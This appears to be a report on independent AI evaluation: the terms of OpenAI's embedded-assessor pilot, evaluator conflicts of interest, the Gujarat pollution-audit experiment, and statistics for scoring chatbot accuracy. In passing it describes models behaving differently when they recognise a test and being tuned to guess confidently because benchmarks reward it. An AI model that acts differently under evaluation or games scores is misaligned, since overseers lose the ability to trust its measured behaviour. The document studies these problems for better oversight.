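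Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one lab's access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts of past runs. OpenAI approves the staff members in advance and decides on any request for more access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results on internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The unredacted findings go to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

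Transluce itself says this is not comparable to an employee's access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on an approved list gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably most deter employees with something worrying to report. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but does not think the pilot fulfils Altman's pledge.

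Full access would not guarantee useful results either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that results are useful now that key companies have committed to letting evaluators in. If the pharmacy gave a lab a desk and a year of chatbot logs, and the lab reported that it had full access and found no serious problems, a reader would learn less than from 400 questions typed into the public website, with the answers published. An inside evaluator has to state which claim it checked, which records it used, and what it would have counted as a failure. If the company chose the records, even careful work supports claims only about those records.

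### Who pays, and what they might want

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says no payment depends on the results. That rule removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a lab still has a reason to please a client that can hire someone else next time.

An industry levy, such as the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed, would stop a single company from rewarding a lenient lab. But the companies would still share an interest in keeping the lab's budget small and its board friendly, which is roughly what critics of FINRA allege about the brokerages. Government funding avoids both problems, but politicians can cut the budget of a lab whose findings embarrass them. They can also pressure the lab over its definitions, and a test of whether chatbots are politically neutral would be an obvious target.

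Foundations can pay for work that nobody would buy, but they may favour work on the risks that interest their donors, some of whom have made money from AI companies or still own shares in them. Subscribers' interests are probably closest to an ordinary reader's, but a lab that depends on subscribers has to keep some results behind a paywall and may prefer dramatic rankings to dull, accurate ones. Few subscribers would pay for months of work inside a company.

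Some evidence from finance suggests that who pays a rater affects the rating. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. That comparison is only suggestive, so Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment.

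### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. No firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but the factories, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, which was less than a proper audit would usually have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

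The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, over two years. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
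4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 56% of measurements were within the legal limit in repeat readings, but auditors reported a compliance rate about 29 percentage points higher. Many of their false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than implausibly clean ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from better firms joining.

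The factories under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. The drop came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. They also introduced all their changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the 80% came from random assignment and how much from the repeat readings. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise them. An AI scheme that copied only the central fund should not be expected to produce the same result.

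Three differences matter for AI:

- **Measurement.** A second team could sample the same chimney with the same instruments. The nearest equivalent is for a second lab to put a random fifth of the questions to the same version of a chatbot, which would work well for factual accuracy. There is no comparable reading for whether a company's safeguards are adequate.
- **Enforcement.** Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. Most access to AI companies is voluntary, and a developer that dislikes its assigned lab may simply refuse.
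- **Supply.** More auditors wanted to join the scheme than it could use, whereas the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous assessments of frontier models.

Factories knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. Testing labs face a similar risk, because a developer that knows when a lab is testing could make its model behave better during the test.

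The effect probably won't be the same size in AI testing, but the main lesson seems likely to apply. The same firms reported differently when their pay no longer depended on the factory and someone might check their work, so a lab's integrity is not much of a safeguard by itself.

### The evaluators' own rules and their critics

Evaluators have written some rules for themselves. Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Among other conditions, the developer must have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose its potential conflicts of interest. An evaluator can fill in the checklist and publish it with its report.

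The forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), applies similar ideas to work inside companies. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations that might do the work. It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No developer owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
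2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their methods, findings and terms. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests, such as security and privacy.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that would survive such results.
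5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

OpenAI's pilot with Transluce meets some of these conditions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and it can take complaints to the board's safety committee. The pilot fails to meet the fifth condition, and it includes a right to request redaction of "other non-public information", which is much broader than the third condition allows.

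Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is too weak because its employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. That is to METR's credit, but the standard should require such disclosures instead of relying on evaluators to volunteer them.

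AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar the developer's competitors from doing so. The evaluator only has to disclose any shares that competitors hold in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman claims only that AEF-1 would not expressly forbid Anthropic from controlling Goodfire, not that Anthropic does control it.

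A similar objection is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A foundation could pay for tests of a company in which its founder owns shares, and readers wouldn't know about the shares.

The hope of future access is harder to deal with. An evaluator who wants to be invited to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one, even if the maker pays it nothing. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce is open about the plan, so readers can take the incentive into account, but this openness does not remove it.

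After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the forum replied by pointing to AEF-1. The detailed criticism of AEF-1 appeared only on 3 December 2026, so a fuller answer may still come. OpenAI's protocols for its inside assessors have a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which may deal with some of the job changes. The forum's letter goes further than the AEF-1 conditions that Bak-Coleman criticises, because it calls for funding that would continue after bad findings. The forum could close the employment and donor gaps by adding a few questions to the checklist. To deal with future access, someone other than the developer would have to decide who gets the next assessment job.

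### A clearinghouse to assign and pay evaluators

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditing firms, oversee them, and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system, which would also help new firms enter the market.

This would copy the first two parts of the Gujarat experiment. A developer in the scheme could no longer pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one, and an auditor would get its next job from the clearinghouse. Steady funding might also ease the shortage of qualified labs.

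The clearinghouse would leave other problems in place. As long as the fee is optional, a developer that expects bad results can stay out. An assigned auditor would still depend on access terms that let it see the developer's records and publish its findings. Neutral assignment also does little about auditors who hope to work for the developer one day, or who share the same few donors. To get the full benefit of the Gujarat scheme, the clearinghouse would need a second team to repeat some of the tests.

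Politics is another risk. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence, so it wants private firms to do the audits under federal oversight. But a federal clearinghouse that decides which firms may work and where would be open to the same influence.

Finally, an independent auditor can still answer too narrow a question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

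### What to look for in a lab's disclosure

Until something like a clearinghouse exists, readers have to judge a lab's independence from what it discloses. Some good practice comes from outside the frontier companies. For example, UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* sets terms for a paid assessment service under which evaluators fix their scenarios and scoring criteria before they see any of the system's answers. The applicant may correct facts but has no control over the ratings. A good disclosure should tell the reader:

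- what kind of access the lab had, which version it tested and when, and whether the company knew that a test was under way;
- what the lab asked to see, what the company refused, and how the refusals affected the conclusions;
- who chose the lab, and whether the company approved individual staff members;
- who paid for the work, including any free computing or equipment, and how much of the lab's income comes from the developer or its competitors;
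- whether any evaluator has worked or consulted for the developer or a competitor in the past four years, is discussing a job with one, or has family or shares there;
- whether the lab's main donors own stakes in AI companies;
- who could delay, redact or block the report, for how long, and whether they did;
- whether the lab fixed its questions and scoring rules before it saw the answers, and whether anyone else has repeated a sample of the tests;
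- whether the lab has agreed to do more work with the developer, or hopes to.

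## How to measure a model's accuracy

Suppose the lab has agreed terms with the pharmacy chain and wants to publish one figure, the share of customers' questions about medicines that the chatbot answers correctly. It has to define which questions count, draw a sample of them, decide on the right answers, put each question to the chatbot (preferably several times), grade the answers, and work out how uncertain the result is. Companies can already buy tests of this kind. For example, the British standards body BSI sells an *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, which tests a client's adapted model against "clearly defined, measurable criteria". Two labs that both test against such criteria could still report quite different accuracy for the same chatbot, because every step involves choices.

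### Choosing the questions and fixing the answers

The population is the whole set of questions that the lab wants its result to describe. For the pharmacy, it might be every question about medicines that customers typed into the chatbot in the past three months. A random sample of 1,000 of these will reflect what customers ask, including their spelling mistakes, while questions written by pharmacists will reflect what pharmacists think customers ask.

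A purely random sample may contain too few of the questions that matter most. If 2% of the questions concern blood thinners, where a small dosing mistake can be serious, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 20 of them. The lab can draw 200 instead, report the model's accuracy on them separately, and count them as 2% of the total when it calculates overall accuracy.

Two tests of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 used questions from different sources. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which used Google's top autocomplete searches word for word. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, which used 15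 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states. Seven were the same everywhere and eight dealt with the state's own rules, and the researchers consulted current and former election officials about them. Google's list is probably closer to what people type, while ISD's questions may be closer to what voters need to know. ISD also chose its states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, so its results describe places where chatbots are likely to make mistakes, not the whole country.

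The lab should write its answer key before it sees any of the chatbot's answers. ISD compiled its key from official sources and included deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes to the law. The lab should also date the key, since a correct answer in June may be wrong by October, and check it for errors. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect chatbot will score about 97%, and rankings of excellent chatbots will partly reflect how often they share the key's mistakes.

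Another decision is whether an incomplete answer counts as correct. In ISD's test, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Accuracy is therefore 71% if incomplete or unclear answers count as wrong, and about 87% if they count as correct. In its summary, ISD counts only the 12% as answers that could mislead voters in a way that affects their ability to vote. But its coding rule defines an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so 71% seems the better figure for anyone worried about harm.

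### How far chance can move a score

Suppose the chatbot answers 820 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly. Another random thousand would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share p of n independent questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n:

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the lab should report 82%, plus or minus 2.4 points. The lab would need four times as many questions to halve that margin.

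The margin matters most when there is a pass mark. The imaginary certificate for the pharmacy required 95% correct answers, and the chatbot got 388 of 400, or 97%. The simple formula gives an interval from 95.3% to 98.7%, with the lower end just above the mark, but it works poorly for scores close to 100%. An exact calculation gives about 94.8% to 98.4%, so the lab can't quite rule out that the chatbot's true accuracy is below 95%. A standard should specify whether the score or the whole interval has to reach the pass mark.

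The certificate also required a test with no dangerous dosing errors. If the chatbot makes such errors at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 400 answers and no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. At that rate, a chatbot that handles 10,000 questions a month would give 75 dangerous answers a month. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the lab would need about 30,000 answers without a dangerous error.

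### Comparing two models

Detecting a small difference between models takes a much larger sample than people tend to expect. If one model answers 82% of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 80% of a different 1,000 correctly, the standard error of the difference is about 1.75 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the second model may be the better one.

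To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of two points, while accepting a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists, the lab needs this many questions for each model:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.82 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

A lab needs far fewer questions to compare two models if it asks both the same ones. Miller (2024) recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and advises testers to calculate the difference question by question instead of comparing two averages. If each model answers a separate sample, one may happen to get more of the hard questions. Using the same questions largely removes that element of luck, and only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison.

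Suppose the better model alone is right on 6% of questions and the weaker model alone on 4%. The gap is still two points, but the lab now needs only about 2,000 questions. If the figures are 11% and 9%, it needs about 3,900. If the two models' mistakes were independent, the models would disagree on about 31% of questions, and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed. In practice, models tend to get the same questions wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang which found that paired analysis can be several times more powerful.

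The method that the same paper builds on includes a check on the tester. The lab runs one model twice and analyses the results as if they came from two different models. If it keeps finding "significant" differences, its error bars are too small. The lab can also include a comparison whose answer it already knows. For example, if it knows that the database of leaflets helps the pharmacy's chatbot, it can test the chatbot with and without the database. A test that misses that difference is unlikely to catch subtler ones.

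Failing to find a difference does not show that two models are equally good. A lab that wants to claim an update made a chatbot no worse should decide beforehand how large a drop would matter, perhaps one point, and then check whether the confidence interval for the change rules out a drop of that size.

### Related questions and repeated runs

Test questions often come in groups, but the calculations so far treat them all as independent. The lab might ask five questions about each of 200 medicines, and a chatbot relying on a faulty leaflet for one medicine may get all five wrong. If the correlation between answers within a group is 0.3, the variance of the score is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as the simple formula gives. The standard error rises from 1.2 to 1.8 points, and the 1,000 questions provide about as much information as 455 independent ones.

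Rewording has a stronger effect. Ten wordings each of 100 questions also make 1,000 prompts, but a chatbot that knows the answer to a question will usually get most of its ten wordings right. With a correlation of 0.8 between wordings of the same question, the true standard error is nearly three times the simple one. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, standard errors that allow for such grouping can be more than three times the usual ones.

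Even when error bars are published, they are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites Messing, who found in 2026 that typical testing procedures report standard errors 40% to 60% below their correct size. If that applied to the pharmacy's result, the correct margin would be 4 to 6 points rather than 2.4.

A second source of noise is the model itself, which may answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Asking each question several times helps, though less than it might seem. If the pharmacy's chatbot always gets 70% of the questions right, always gets 6% wrong, and gets the other 24% right half the time, its average is 82%. With 1,000 questions, asking each one five times instead of once cuts the standard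 error from 1.2 points to 1.0, and no number of repeats would bring it below 0.94. Asking 5,000 different questions once each would produce the same number of answers and cut the error to about 0.5.

New questions are therefore usually a better use of a lab's resources than repeated runs, if the lab can write and check enough of them. The exception is a test that covers the whole population of questions, such as one that asks for the voter registration deadline in every US state. Since the questions aren't a sample, chance variation comes only from the model's own inconsistency, and repeated runs can remove most of it.

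Repeated runs also show which questions the chatbot always answers correctly and which it gets right only some of the time. An average score doesn't show this difference, which matters to a customer who asks about a child's dose and gets the right answer only half the time. The lab could report the share of questions that the chatbot got right on every run, which in this example would be little more than 70%.

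### Whether to penalise wrong answers

A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. How a lab scores abstentions can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, model A gets 70 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 10. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 40. Each right answer earns one point and each abstention earns nothing.

| Points lost for each wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
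|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 55 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 |

The ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Model A leads if there is no penalty, the two tie at a penalty of one point, and model B leads at two. A lab could also report accuracy on attempted questions alone, which is 78% for A and 92% for B, but a model could get a perfect score on that measure by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest. Readers need to see the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers separately.

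Most tests use the scoring rule in the first row of the table. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge in many subjects, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Under this rule, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. If it guesses on the other 40, it will score about 70. If it answers "I don't know" to them, it will score 60.

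Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because developers tune them to do well on tests, and guessing improves test scores. The paper traces the original errors to statistical pressures in training, which arise when a model can't distinguish false statements from facts. Scoring then gives developers little reason to remove the habit. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change the scoring of the main existing benchmarks, because a few extra tests of hallucination would not outweigh all the others that reward it. Their argument about incentives is convincing, but scoring is probably not the only incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

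A penalty for wrong answers determines how confident a model must be before answering raises its expected score. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. That threshold rises to 67% for a penalty of two points and 90% for nine.

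The lab should base the penalty on the consequences of a mistake. At the pharmacy, a wrong dose is much worse than advice to ask the pharmacist, so a penalty of nine points might be reasonable for questions about doses but far too high for questions about whether a tablet contains lactose. Very high penalties favor models that decline to answer. At 12 points per wrong answer, both models in the table would score below zero, and a chatbot that declined every question would beat them. When testing a model directly, the lab can state the penalty in the instructions so that the model can adjust. When testing a product, it should ask questions as customers do, without mentioning a penalty.

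In Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism reports that chatbots that search the web were generally bad at declining questions they could not answer accurately, and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. In the test by Innovating for the Public Good, 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If 14% of the answers a chatbot did give were wrong in both languages, it would give about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions in English and fewer than 10 in Spanish. A scorecard that counted only wrong answers would rank the Spanish service higher, although it helped fewer people.

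### Mistakes by the grader

A lab with thousands of answers will probably use an automatic grader, which is an AI model that marks the answers of another. Suppose the grader rejects 5% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones. If the chatbot's true accuracy is 80%, the lab will measure

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78, or 78%.

The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out here, but not at other levels of accuracy. The same grader would give a chatbot with a true accuracy of 40% a score of 44%, and one with a true accuracy of 97% a score of about 92.5%. The second chatbot would fail the pharmacy's 95% standard only because of the grader's mistakes. Almost two thirds of the answers the grader marked wrong would be right, so a pharmacist should review the rejected answers before the lab publishes anything. Reviewing only those would push the score too high, because wrong answers that the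 grader had passed would still count as correct, so the pharmacist has to check a sample of both passed and rejected answers.

A lab that knows the grader's error rates can correct the measured accuracy. With the rates above, true accuracy is (measured accuracy − 0.10) / 0.85, which turns 78% back into 80%. The lab has to estimate those rates from answers that people have marked. To measure the 5% rate to within two points, it would need about 450 answers that experts have marked right. A thousand answers from this chatbot would include only about 200 wrong ones, enough to measure the 10% rate to within about four points. The final margin of error should include the uncertainty in both rates as well as the sampling error.

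Labs often report a simpler figure, the share of answers on which the grader and human experts agree, but this doesn't show whether the grader's errors raise or lower the measured accuracy. In the example, agreement is 94%. A grader that rejected 7.5% of right answers and caught every wrong one would also agree with the experts 94% of the time, but it would give an accuracy of 74%. A grader that accepted every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones would have the same agreement and give an accuracy of 86%. For this reason, the 86% agreement that Forum AI reports for its judges doesn't show whether NewsBench makes chatbots look better or worse than they are.

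Instructions revised to fit one set of answers will also usually produce less agreement with human graders on new answers. Pew Research Center used an AI model to sort written survey responses and revised the instructions several times until the model's decisions agreed satisfactorily with human ones, at 89%. This is a sensible way to improve a grader, but a lab should measure the final error rates on answers that played no part in the revisions.

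The hardest problem for a scorecard is a grader whose error rate differs between models. Suppose two chatbots are both right 80% of the time, but the grader rejects 5% of one's right answers and 10% of the other's because the other writes longer answers. If the grader makes no other errors, the chatbots will score 76% and 72%, and the lab will report a four-point gap that doesn't exist. Adding more questions would only make the lab more confident in that gap. The lab needs to check the grader separately for each model, and ideally hide from the human markers which model wrote each answer.

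ISD used two methods. For ordinary voting questions, an AI model first compared each answer with the key and flagged possible problems, then seven analysts coded the answers by hand. Analysts later independently reviewed a sample of 300 answers. For leading questions built on false or misleading claims, an AI model did the coding and analysts checked 5% of its work, which would be about 30 of 600 answers. They judged its coding between 92% and 100% accurate. Even if they had found no mistakes in 30 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of 3/n. The first method is slower but gives much better grounds for trusting the result.

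### The broadcasters' test of news answers

The best-known outside test of chatbots on news comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, had professional journalists review how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about news and current affairs. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 edition in July 2026. The products have changed a great deal since that edition, so its results are a poor guide to how well they work today.

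People usually quote the finding that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant issue, but that figure includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information. The two add up to more than 45%, so some answers had both. The 20% figure is the better measure of how often the assistants got the news badly wrong.

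Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, but EBU (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing. The result is therefore good evidence that Gemini handled sources badly in 2025, but weak evidence that it got more facts wrong than its competitors.

Working journalists from many countries are well placed to judge chatbots' answers because they know their own stories and languages. But they also work for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences and care a great deal about credit for their reporting, which may explain why sourcing weighs so heavily in the headline figure. The sourcing problems are still real, but a lab should publish the components alongside any combined number, as the EBU did.

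The study followed an earlier one by the BBC alone. The EBU and BBC report improvements since then but caution that readers can't directly compare results from many broadcasters with the BBC's first results. Any change in the overall figure could come from the new questions, languages and reviewers as well as from better chatbots.

### Two tests of voting questions

Innovating for the Public Good tested seven products in autumn 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The firm Dewey Digital ran the test and had analysed 151,872 answers by late October. The questions covered voting rules and candidates in 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

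Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. These rates come from the October sample, so the total of more than 150,000 answers does not make them more precise.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) gave the companies a chance to respond. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its API. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

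Anthropic's objection is plausible. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through APIs, and they warn that the APIs may lack the standing instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. An API test can still support a claim about the model, but the nonprofit's claim was about what voters see, so repeating the test on the web was the right response. But "comparable" is hard to assess without numbers. The strongest reply would be to put a few hundred of the same questions to both interfaces on the same day, have markers grade the answers without knowing which interface each came from, and publish the difference with its margin of error.

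ISD's June 2026 results show a similar pattern. In English, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 66% for Grok 4.3, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 63% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. Forum AI also found far fewer errors from ChatGPT than from Claude. Since three tests with different questions and graders found this gap, it was probably real in the versions tested. The tests don't settle the dispute about interfaces, because ISD mostly used APIs too.

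ISD calculated each percentage from 150 questions, each asked once. If we treat the samples as unrelated, the gap of about five points between GPT-5.5 and Gemini has a margin of error of nearly eight points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. A paired analysis might narrow that margin. The 25-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude is far too large to be due to chance. The four lowest scores are too close together to rank, and ISD adds that Muse Spark's score isn't directly comparable because analysts had to type its questions into Meta's chatbot by hand.

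ISD's comparison of languages is more reliable because ISD asked each model matching questions in English and Spanish. Across all six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish, with drops from 7 points for GPT-5.5 to more than 20 for Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini.

The error rates in these tests are hard to compare because the tests covered different chatbots and questions. ISD found 12% of English answers wrong or outdated and Innovating for the Public Good found 13.9%, but Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers in Forum AI's test contained at least one factual error. Forum AI's measure also depends on how much a chatbot writes. If each factual statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently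 of the others, an answer with three statements has about a 6% chance of containing an error, and one with ten has about an 18% chance. A chatbot could therefore lower its error rate on this measure just by writing less. A lab that counts answers with any error should also report the number of errors per statement and how many of those errors would matter to someone who acted on the answer.

### The same benchmark under different conditions

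Scores on the same questions can still be impossible to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes what developers did with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. Its author had also written OpenAI's explanation of why the benchmark no longer usefully measured programming ability.

Developers' headline scores often appear side by side, even though their testing methods differ. Anthropic changed its method in nearly every release after Claude 3.7. It tested that model on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged the results of 25 attempts, then went back to five for later models. OpenAI used only 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards and averaged four attempts,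 while Google averaged ten for Gemini 3 and seems to have used all 500 tasks.

Averaging over 25 attempts instead of five makes a score more precise but should not systematically raise or lower it. Leaving out tasks can shift the score systematically. If a model scores 80% on 477 of 500 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9%, depending on how it would do on the missing 23, and that range is wider than many of the gaps that developers advertise. Tools and reasoning can change the score more, because they change what the model can do.

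Combining attempts into one answer is different from averaging their scores. For AIME, a school mathematics competition, OpenAI at first took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, and later from eight. By GPT-5 it seems to have dropped this method and given the model tools. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, its average over many attempts is 60%, but a majority vote among nine attempts would be right about 73% of the time. Both figures are valid, but only the average describes what a user who asks once will get.

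The post proposes that outside organisations use one standard method to run the benchmarks that developers report. A developer would submit its model at least a week before release, and the tester would publish the results at launch. One objection is that developers train models to work with particular tools, so a standard set-up may understate what some models can do. The post suggests that the tester could publish scores from both the standard set-up and the developer's own. That would cost more, but it would let readers separate the quality of the model from the quality of the tools around it. For now, a lab comparing its own result with a developer's has to match the tasks, tools, reasoning settings and number of attempts. Many of OpenAI's published results don't include enough detail to do that.

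## How a published score loses its validity

Suppose the lab publishes that the pharmacy's chatbot answers 82% of customers' questions correctly, plus or minus 2.4 points. The margin covers only chance in the choice of questions. The 82% can still mislead readers if the model saw the questions in training, if the company submitted the luckiest of several versions, if the model recognised the test and behaved differently, or if the chatbot has changed since. Using more questions would reduce the effect of picking the luckiest version but would not help with the other three problems.

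### Questions that leak into training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which can easily include a public benchmark or a forum page that discusses it. The model may then repeat an answer without being able to handle a similar question. If a chatbot could answer 70% of the questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a random fifth, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%.

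The usual sign of contamination is a lower score on new questions of the same kind. The new questions might be harder, so the lab should also run both sets on an older model whose training ended before the first set was published. If only the newer model does worse on the new questions, contamination is the likely reason. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that if everyone gets 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Such uniformly high scores are weaker evidence, because the models may also have become good at the task.

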